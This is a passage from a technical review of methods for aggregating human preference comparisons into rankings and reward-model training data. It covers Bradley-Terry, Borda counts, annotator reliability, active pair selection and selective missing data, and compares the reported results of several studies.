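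Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of annotator with different interests. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Small neural networks trained in the usual way scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second. With the weights, each topic's average score stayed about the same across the two datasets, and romance scored highest on both.

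This test used a single prompt with simulated annotators and deliberately distinct topics, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. The method also assumes that annotators value nearby responses almost equally. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ in a single digit, and a text representation that places them close together would treat a wrong answer as a near-copy of the right one.

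The developer also has to choose the size and shape of the space. The researchers used a cube that includes points no sensible answer would occupy, and they got similar results with a narrower space. A developer who cares about the answers a model actually produces might weight common answers more heavily, which would make some of the duplication legitimate.

### Estimating annotators' reliability

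Both kinds of weighting count all annotators' judgements as equally reliable. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the annotators' reliability together with the scores. They give annotator t a reliability β(t) between −1 and 1 and set

P(i beats j, judged by t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t) · (s(i) − s(j)))).

An annotator with β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse response. The algorithm alternates between the two sets of unknowns:

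1. For each comparison, calculate κ from the current estimates. This number is 1/4 when the predicted outcome is even and falls as the outcome becomes more certain.
2. Set each annotator's reliability to Σ d/(2 · Σ κ · d²), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's in each of that annotator's comparisons. Annotators who mostly choose the lower-scored response get a negative value.
3. Solve a set of linear equations for the scores, in which an annotator with reliability near zero has almost no influence.
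4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, then return to step 1.

An earlier method, Crowd-BT (2013), models each annotator as following the true scores with some probability and the reversed scores otherwise. According to Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to set annotators' initial reliabilities, while their method does not.

On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, the new method ordered 79.21 percent of pairs correctly and plain Bradley-Terry 79.01 percent. On 11,763 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read, the new method scored 69.59 percent, plain Bradley-Terry 68.04 percent and Crowd-BT 70.02 percent. The new method's advantage over plain Bradley-Terry was much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44 percent of all workers. Plain Bradley-Terry then lost a lot of accuracy,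 and the methods that model reliability lost less.

Age and reading level have correct answers, so someone who consistently disagrees with the others is probably wrong. That doesn't follow for preferences. Suppose seven annotators prefer short answers and three prefer long ones, and each chooses their preferred kind 90 percent of the time. Short answers win 66 percent of the comparisons, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit puts them ahead by 0.66. The reliability model gives the seven a value of 1 and the three a value of −1, so the minority's votes for long answers count as evidence for short ones. It then puts short answers ahead by 2.20, the lead they would have if all ten annotators preferred them.

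Restricting reliability to zero or above doesn't help the three annotators in the minority. Their reliability becomes zero, so their rankings don't affect the fit, and the lead is still 2.20.

The data can't show which group is right, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the likelihood unchanged. A developer must choose the sign, and choosing the one that makes most annotators reliable builds the majority's view into the definition of reliability. Estimating reliability from repeated questions or from questions with factual answers would be safer. An annotator whose β is strongly negative across many prompts is consistent, and may have misread the scale or may want something different from an assistant.

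Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a model that targets a more specific kind of error by letting each annotator's choices depend partly on irrelevant features, such as a response's position on the screen. Removing the effect of screen position is much easier to justify than removing disagreement.

Another option is to train a system that can give different groups of users different responses, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) do in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They measure distortion, which is the average value a group would get from its best fixed mix of responses, divided by the value it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a maximal lottery serving everyone. The system needs each user's group memberships, and the developer must choose the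 groups in advance.

### Assigning pairs and slates

A developer who has not yet collected the data can avoid many of these corrections by having software include each pair independently with the same known probability. Ranking theory commonly assumes this kind of sampling, and *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does too. But with few responses, random selection can split the comparison graph into separate pieces. If each of the six pairs among four responses has a 50 percent chance of inclusion, this happens 41 percent of the time.

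Overlapping slates can guarantee equal coverage. Seven responses, A to G, fit into seven slates of three:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF.

Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one slate. If the same number of annotators rank each slate completely, Bradley-Terry and Borda scoring give the same order. The software should assign the slates at random so that differences between annotators don't become differences between pairs.

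In a simulation in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), pairs taken from ranked lists gave worse results than the same number of direct comparisons, as expected of pairs that depend on each other. The lists were still much more cost-efficient.

If some pairs already have data, the developer must decide which comparisons to add. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the error for a pair to its *effective resistance*, treating the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each compared pair acts as a resistor, and its resistance falls as it gets more comparisons. Resistances add up along a path, and a second path between the same two items lowers the effective resistance between them.

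In the earlier chain of four responses, the estimated gap between B and C had a variance of 0.5. Nine more comparisons of B with C would reduce it to 0.25. Nine comparisons of A with C would reduce it to 0.30, because they open a second path from B to C through A. The comparisons of A with C would also test the model, since the gap between A and C should equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

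### Comparisons across prompts

A reward model scores every response with the same function, so the method does not require the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) propose also asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts.

The argument for comparing responses to different prompts is that such pairs differ more in quality and are therefore easier to judge. Annotators' average accuracy is provably at least as high on these pairs as on pairs from the same prompt, under two assumptions. The first is that the scores of responses to one prompt have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, whose centre and spread may vary by prompt. The second is that annotators make fewer mistakes as the difference in scores grows, with diminishing gains.

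With normally distributed scores and one level of annotator skill, 67.5 percent of judgements between answers to the same prompt are correct. If average answer quality varies as much between prompts as individual answers vary within a prompt, the total variance doubles. The paper's formula then gives 72.5 percent correct for pairs of answers to different prompts.

More accurate labels don't necessarily make a better reward model. A comparison across prompts may be easy only because one prompt gets better answers than the other, in which case it gives little information about which answer to either prompt is better. Reinforcement learning mainly needs the score differences within a prompt. In the idealised version described earlier, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the trained model. Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in a score difference also favours close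 pairs, because it grows when one side is almost certain to win.

Annotators may also find comparing responses to different prompts strange. Choosing between a good poem and a mediocre proof requires a common standard, and different people may use different ones. Sun and colleagues mention a related method from 2024, RPO, which compares responses to identical and similar questions and weights the comparisons by similarity. Staying close to the original prompt would make a common standard easier to find, but would give up some of the extra variation in quality.

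### Choosing pairs as the data arrive

Active selection uses the judgements collected so far to choose the next pair. It can save money, but it makes coverage uneven and dependent on earlier results. Suppose a response has a 50 percent chance of winning each comparison, and a developer compares it a second time only if it wins the first. Its recorded win rate will average 37.5 percent, because a response that loses its first comparison doesn't get a second one that could raise its rate.

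Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, discuss this problem in education, where teachers rank essays by comparing pairs. They cite Bramley's warning that adaptive selection inflates the usual reliability statistics. Their method sometimes chooses a pair at random, and they use this to prove that the estimates converge. In their simulations, a rule based on the uncertainty of each pair's outcome gave the best rankings when judgements had low or moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a rule that aimed to separate the items' estimated scores did better.

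Brodkey and colleagues compare uniform and active selection directly. Their active method draws one response from the mix that the current system would give the user and the other uniformly from the rest. With m responses, the probability of asking about i and j is

(p(i) + p(j))/(m − 1),

where p(i) is the probability that the system currently gives response i. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the method compares A with B four times as often as C with D. An unweighted Bradley-Terry fit to such data could easily give the wrong order.

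The algorithm corrects for this by dividing each comparison's contribution by the probability of asking about that pair at that moment. The algorithm sets this probability itself, so it doesn't have to estimate it. The average squared contribution includes terms of the form p(j)²/(probability of asking about i and j). These terms don't become large for rarely compared pairs, because a pair is rare only when the system seldom gives either response, and then p(j) is small too. With m responses, the number of comparisons needed for the same guaranteed error grows with m − 1 under active selection and with m(m − 1)/2 under uniform selection. For six responses, these factors are 5 and 15.

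The measured gains were smaller. On the coffee ratings, active selection reduced average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.0913 to 1.0795. In the second test, a language model playing different people rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and active selection reduced the same measure from 1.0986 to 1.0695. Active selection needed about half the comparisons to match the final result of uniform selection in that test, but it had no consistent advantage early in the coffee test. The two methods also scale their updates differently, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

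These results concern a system that chooses responses directly, without a reward model. A developer who reuses actively collected comparisons to train a reward model should keep the probability of each query, because if those probabilities changed during collection, the correction is impossible without them.

### Recording what each annotator saw

Storing a few extra fields would remove much of the guesswork about missing entries:

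- the slate that the annotator saw, in its order on the screen;
- whether each response was ranked, seen but left unranked, or not shown;
- every tie, skip and rejection, with the annotator's reason if they give one;
- the probability with which the software chose that pair or slate.

In the earlier example with ten annotators, the second field would show whether the six who left C out had seen it.

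Recording skipped comparisons doesn't correct for them, because the annotators who skip may have different preferences from those who answer. A developer can ask a random sample of the skippers again. In the earlier case, 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, but half of them skip the comparison, so A gets only 30 of the 70 recorded judgements. If six randomly chosen skippers then answer and each gets a weight of 5, they represent all 30 skippers, and A's share returns to 60 percent. This works even though skipping depended on preference, as long as all six answer.

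### Reporting the range of possible rankings

If a developer does not know why entries are missing and cannot go back to ask the annotators, they can report every group ranking that the missing entries allow. Voting theorists call a response a *possible winner* if it comes first under at least one way of completing the rankings, and a *necessary winner* if it comes first under all of them.

Of the ten annotators in the earlier example, six ranked A above B and left C out, and four ranked C, A, B. If x of the six would have placed C first, y second and the rest last, Borda scoring gives A 16 − x points, B 6 − x − y, and C 8 + 2x + y.

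| Response | Fewest points | Most points | Possible winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 6 | No |
| C | 8 | 20 | Yes |

B comes last in every completion, so the developer can report that result with certainty. There is no necessary winner. C beats A when 3x + y is more than 8, which is certain if at least three of the six annotators would have put C first. If at most one would have, C can at best tie with A.

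A wins in 325 of the 729 completions, C wins in 308, and they tie in 96. These counts can be read as probabilities only by assuming that every completion is equally likely, as averaging over completions does. The range doesn't require that assumption. It can also show how much follow-up would settle the result. For example, if four of the six say they would have put C last, A becomes a necessary winner.

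Under Borda scoring, it is easy to test whether a response is a necessary winner. For each rival, the developer completes every ranking in the way that helps that rival most and checks whether the response still leads. Possible winners are harder to find because a single completion has to put the response ahead of all its rivals. This problem is NP-hard for general partial rankings, but a program can often try every combination of completions when the slate is small.

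The same approach works for a pair with no comparisons. If none of the forty annotators compares B with C, let q be the unknown share who would prefer B. With equal weight for each pair, A's average win rate is 0.575, B's is (0.4 + q)/2 and C's is (1.45 − q)/2. B comes first if q is above 0.75, A if it is between 0.30 and 0.75, and C if it is below 0.30. The Bradley-Terry fit gave a single order, based on an assumed q of 0.45.

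Suppose ten of the forty annotators compare B with C, and nine of them prefer B. If the other thirty could have any preference, then q, the share of all forty who prefer B to C, lies between 9/40 and 39/40, and any of the three responses could still win. If software chose the ten at random, a standard 95 percent interval for q runs from about 0.60 to 0.98, which rules out C as the winner but not A.

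## Measured accuracy on incomplete data

Most tests of these methods delete judgements at random, and many use simulated judges. They measure how well a method works with few or uneven comparisons, but seldom how well it works when annotators' preferences affect which judgements are missing.

### Random pairs, round robins and tournaments

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares ways of choosing pairs and scoring items, using 500 to 20,000 simulated comparisons. The 100 items have true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Items of equal value tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the difference in value grows. According to the paper, an item with a 100-point lead has a 64 percent chance of winning, but the printed formula gives 56 percent. Accuracy is the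 correlation between the estimated and true values.

With about 550 comparisons of random pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit beat Borda counts, even though the Borda version gave every item the same number of comparisons. Borda counts from a full round robin, which compares each of the 4,950 pairs once, reached a correlation of about 0.96. The researchers' own method, Swiss InfoGain, did better still. It runs in rounds, like a chess tournament, and each round favours the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

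Results for the larger budgets are averages over 100 runs. Round-robin Borda clearly outperformed Swiss InfoGain only above 15,000 comparisons, and Bradley-Terry on random pairs needed 20,000 to match round-robin Borda. How much Swiss InfoGain reduces the number of comparisons is uncertain. It needed about 550 in the first experiment, a ninth of a round robin, but averaged just under 2,500 in the second, about half of a round robin.

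These results don't show that Borda scoring is better than Bradley-Terry when data is plentiful. On a round robin, a fully converged Bradley-Terry fit would give the same order as Borda. The researchers changed which pairs were compared and the scoring method at the same time, and never fitted Bradley-Terry to the round robin.

Their Bradley-Terry fit also takes only 20 small gradient steps from zero. With 550 comparisons, each item has 11 on average, and 20 steps at the printed step size typically cover less than half the distance to the maximum-likelihood scores. Stopping early acts like a penalty on large scores, so it may have raised or lowered accuracy. By 5,000 comparisons, 20 steps are enough.

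The task differs from reward-model training in that all the simulated judges share one set of values, the items have no text, and no reward model is trained. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their methods as ways to collect better data, not as replacements for Bradley-Terry, because a reward model must also score responses that nobody compared. The scale differs too, since a round robin takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items but only six for four responses, and one ranking of the four supplies all six.

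### Peer grading with assigned bundles

In large online courses, students can grade each other by ranking a few classmates' papers. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2015) simulated this with about 1,000 students in *Aggregating Partial Rankings with Applications to Peer Grading*. Each student ranked k papers, and each paper went to exactly k students. First place earned k points, second place k − 1, and so on down to 1. Accuracy was the share of all pairs of papers that the final ranking put in the right order.

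Borda works here because the software assigns papers to bundles at random. The other papers in a bundle are a random sample of the class, so a paper's position in its bundle estimates its position in the class. If all graders rank correctly and no two papers share more than one bundle, the expected share of pairs in the right order is at least 1 − c/k. If papers can share more than one bundle, the guarantee weakens to 1 − c′/√k. Neither bound depends on the number of students.

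The constants in the proof are very loose. With c = 16√(3π), about 49, the stronger bound is below zero for any bundle smaller than 50 papers. The simulations did far better:

| Papers per grader | Borda, random bundles | Borda, isolated groups | Serial method, random bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% | 66.8% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 77.1% | 86.8% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 84.3% | 97.2% |
| 12 | 96.3% | 87.3% | 98.9% |

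In an isolated group, k graders rank the same k papers, and no one else grades them. No chain of comparisons links one group to another, yet Borda scoring still orders most pairs correctly, because a paper that comes second of eight is probably in the top half of the class. The same inference would fail across prompts if one prompt had much better responses than another.

Random serial dictatorship takes the rankings in random order and accepts each pairwise result unless it contradicts those already accepted. It then decides the remaining pairs at random, adding any results that each decision implies. This works well when every grader is right, but an early mistake can block correct results that come later.

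Caragiannis and colleagues then added errors. At a noise level of 30 percent, for example, each grader has a fixed chance between 70 and 100 percent of ordering any pair correctly, and the simulation redraws a grader's answers if they form a cycle. MC4, the third method in the test, is a random walk that moves from one paper to another if more graders preferred the second. With eight papers per grader, the results were:

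| Noise level | Borda | Serial method | MC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

Borda scoring was the most accurate method at every noise level above zero, for bundles of five, eight and twelve. Adding up points lets one grader's mistakes cancel another's. The study did not include a Bradley-Terry fit, so it doesn't show which of the two methods is better for noisy bundles.

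### Guarantees for counting wins

The peer-grading theorem assumes perfect graders, but Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, allow any set of preference rates, including cyclic ones. They rank items by number of wins. An item's true score is its chance of beating an item drawn at random from all n, where drawing the item itself counts as half a win.

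Each pair gets r chances to be compared, and each chance produces a comparison with the same probability p. Let Δ be the gap in true score between the last item that belongs in the top group and the first that doesn't. If

Δ ≥ 8 · √(log n/(n · p · r)),

then counting wins picks the wrong top group with probability at most 1/n¹⁴. The product n · p · r is roughly the number of comparisons each item takes part in, so halving the gap requires four times as much data.

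No method can do much better in the worst case. If the gap can be as small as one seventh of the same square root, any method fails at least one time in seven on some set of preferences, even if the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. Knowing that the model is right can therefore reduce the gap required in the worst case only by a constant factor.

That constant matters for small slates. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A to each of B, C and D, which are equally good. A's true score is 0.575 and the others' are 0.475, a gap of 0.1. Shah and Wainwright also give a weaker condition, with 4 in place of 8, that limits the error to 1/n². In this example, that limit is about 6 percent, and meeting the condition requires 555 comparisons of every pair.

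*On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tightens this result and extends it to slates of m items. For the four responses above, its bound requires 97 comparisons of every pair. A normal approximation suggests about 50 would be enough, still many more than the three to five judgements per pair in a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference.

The extended version allows any scoring rule whose points run from 1 for first place down to no less than 0. The required gap becomes

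Δ ≥ α · √(log n/L),

where L is the expected number of observed rankings that contain a given item. A larger α means a smaller risk of error. When p is at most one half, the probability of choosing the wrong top k is no more than k(n − k)/n^(α²/(4 − 2p)). A slate of four adds one appearance to four items at once, so it contributes twice as much to L as a single pair does.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, any scoring rule that gives fewer points to lower positions puts the items in the right order on average. The choice of points then affects only how quickly that order emerges. In their simulation with ten items and slates of four, evenly spaced points from 1 down to 0 had the lowest error.

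### Why selective gaps break the guarantees

Both guarantees for counting assume that software or chance determines which data are missing. Shah and Wainwright require every pair to have the same probability p of being observed, regardless of which item would win. Chen and colleagues require every slate of m items to have the same chance of producing a ranking, and each ranking must be either complete or absent. An annotator violates these conditions by leaving out responses she dislikes or by skipping slates in which every response is bad.

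In the example with A, B, C and D, suppose 100 annotators judge each pair, but only half of the judgements involving A reach the dataset. A gets 3 × 30 = 90 wins. B gets 20 wins over A and 50 over each of C and D, for a total of 120. Counting wins now ranks A last, even though it is the best response.

Dividing by the number of comparisons solves that problem, since A has won 60 percent of its comparisons and B 48 percent. It doesn't help if half of the annotators who prefer A skip the comparison and everyone else answers. A's win rate then falls to 43 percent, as in the earlier example of selective skipping, while B's is 52 percent. A Bradley-Terry fit also ranks A last.

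The peer-grading theorem has the same weakness. It requires every grader to rank the whole bundle, because a paper a grader omits would get no points, while the last-place paper gets one.

### Counting against Spectral MLE

Two of these studies test counting against Spectral MLE, a 2015 method that starts from a random-walk estimate and adjusts it using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Shah and Wainwright simulated 500 items, compared every pair equally often and used each method to identify the best 125. Both methods succeeded when the preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model or a similar model with normal noise. When one item broke the pattern, or when two groups of people had opposite preferences, counting succeeded but Spectral MLE often failed.

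This test favours counting because it used enough comparisons to meet the conditions of the counting guarantee and defined the "true" top items as those with the highest average win rates. It also does not test the full maximum-likelihood fit, which, if finite, would have chosen the same 125 items as counting because coverage was equal.

The researchers' tests on human data come closer to the size of a reward-model slate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, answered questions with known answers:

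| Task | Items | Comparisons | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pair of cities is further apart | 16 | 408 | 17% |
| Which piano note is higher | 10 | 265 | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 8 | 184 | 40% |

Shah and Wainwright used data with an average of three to seven judgements per pair. They kept random samples of 10 to 100 percent of the comparisons, repeated each test 100 times and recorded errors in identifying the top quarter of the items. Counting wins consistently produced fewer errors than Spectral MLE. However, the comparisons were removed at random, and the questions had right answers, which preferences between responses often lack.

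With slates of four from a Plackett-Luce model, Chen and colleagues found that plain Borda counting was competitive with Spectral MLE when most rankings were observed, but less so when few were. With few rankings, some items appear more often than others by chance, which raises their point totals. Averaging the points within each slate before adding them up largely removed Borda counting's disadvantage.

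The researchers also used the sushi rankings from the earlier experiments, keeping seven randomly chosen kinds of the ten in each person's ranking. Borda counting found the top three more often than Spectral MLE. But they defined the correct top three by Borda scoring on all 5,000 complete rankings, so the result mainly shows that Borda on partial data agrees with Borda on full data.

### Win rates, maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality

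Counting does much worse when most pairs have no comparisons at all. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, tested this with a spectral method like Makur and Singh's, whose random walk works as follows:

1. From the current item, pick each item compared with it with probability 1/D, where D is the largest number of opponents any item has.
2. Move to the chosen item with a probability equal to its win rate against the current one. Otherwise stay.
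3. Repeat. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

Under a Bradley-Terry model, if the time spent on each item is proportional to its strength g, the flow from i to j is proportional to g(i) · g(j)/(g(i) + g(j)). The flow from j to i is the same, so these shares of time are stable and the scores recover the strengths. This requires dividing by the same D for every item. An older random walk, MC3, divides by each item's own number of opponents, which inflates the scores of items with many opponents.

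The simulation had 400 items whose strengths covered a tenfold range. Each item was compared with about 60 others chosen at random, so roughly 15 percent of pairs had data. The error measure counted misordered pairs, with more weight on those that differed more in strength. Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood had almost the same error, which shrank as the number of comparisons per pair grew, while the pooled win rate's error levelled off above zero.

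More comparisons can't remove that error because it comes from which opponents each item happens to be compared with. With 60 random opponents per item, the typical error for an item in the middle of a ranking of 400 items is about 14 places. Averaging by opponent makes no difference because every compared pair has the same number of comparisons.

In further simulations, the errors of both Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood were almost equal to the Cramér-Rao bound, the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimates. Rank Centrality was about ten times faster to compute than maximum likelihood. The simulated data followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which favors both methods.

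For human data, Negahban and colleagues used a *Washington Post* poll in which readers compared random pairs of 67 political figures and chose who had had the worst year. Starting with votes on every pair, they deleted whole pairs at random and measured how far each method's ranking moved from its ranking on all the votes. The rankings from Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood moved less than the ranking from the pooled win rate. Like the coarsening experiments on sushi, this measures stability, not whether the original ranking was right.

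Sports results show how opponents affect rankings. In the one-day cricket data, England won 60 percent of 60 matches and Scotland won 60 percent of 15, so they tie on pooled win rate. A Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty ranks England first of 16 teams and Scotland seventh.

The NASCAR data show the opposite danger. Adjusting for opponents does not make up for having little data on an item. Unregularised Rank Centrality placed two drivers first and second of 83, although each had entered only one race and their average finish was fourth. With regularisation they fell to 11th and 12th, and a penalised Bradley-Terry fit put them 23rd and 24th.

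The two sets of results on human data are probably compatible. In the poll, deleting whole pairs changed each figure's mix of opponents, and adjusting for opponents corrects that. The Mechanical Turk data had only a few error-prone judgements per pair, so chance errors mattered more. Counting is less sensitive to a single upset than a fit that passes the upset's effect on to other items. But the studies used different fitting methods and accuracy measures, so this explanation is untested.

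### Reward models trained on different labels

None of these experiments trains a reward model. The nearest recent test, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), uses many base models to compare regression on HelpSteer2 ratings with Bradley-Terry training on HelpSteer2-Preference, which labels the same samples with comparisons. The regression models did much better, whereas earlier work had found the two methods about equal for models with around 70 billion parameters.

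The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the preference dataset leaves out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart. The comparison also changes both the kind of judgement and the training loss at once. It therefore doesn't show whether a developer should merge several annotators' rankings by Borda scoring, take the majority's choice on each pair, or pool every comparison.

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains the same reward model on the same judgements aggregated by Borda scoring and by Bradley-Terry fitting. Theoretical results can't replace such an experiment because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, real training uses only a sparse sample of comparisons and the model must generalise across prompts. A useful test would start with several complete rankings of each slate, delete entries both at random and according to preference, and compare each reward model's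 predictions with the choices of held-out annotators.

The table lists the conditions of each test and the method that did better.

| Condition | Method that did better | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, about 550 comparisons of random pairs | Bradley-Terry over Borda counts | Simulated (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos) |
| 100 items, more than 15,000 comparisons | Round-robin Borda over Bradley-Terry on random pairs, until about 20,000 | Simulated (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos) |
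| Random bundles of five or more, graders always right | Serial method or MC4 over Borda | Simulated (Caragiannis and colleagues) |
| Random bundles of five or more, graders make mistakes | Borda over the serial method and MC4 | Simulated (Caragiannis and colleagues) |
| Equal coverage, preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry | Counting wins over Spectral MLE | Simulated (Shah and Wainwright) |
| 8 to 16 items, comparisons deleted at random | Counting wins over Spectral MLE | Human answers to factual questions (Shah and Wainwright) |
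| Slates of four, few rankings observed | Spectral MLE over plain Borda | Simulated (Chen and colleagues) |
| Random seven of ten kinds of sushi | Borda over Spectral MLE, with Borda defining the right answer | Human rankings (Chen and colleagues) |
| 15 percent of pairs compared, Bradley-Terry holds | Maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality over the pooled win rate | Simulated (Negahban and colleagues) |
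| Whole pairs deleted at random from a poll | Maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality over the pooled win rate, judged by stability | Human votes (Negahban and colleagues) |
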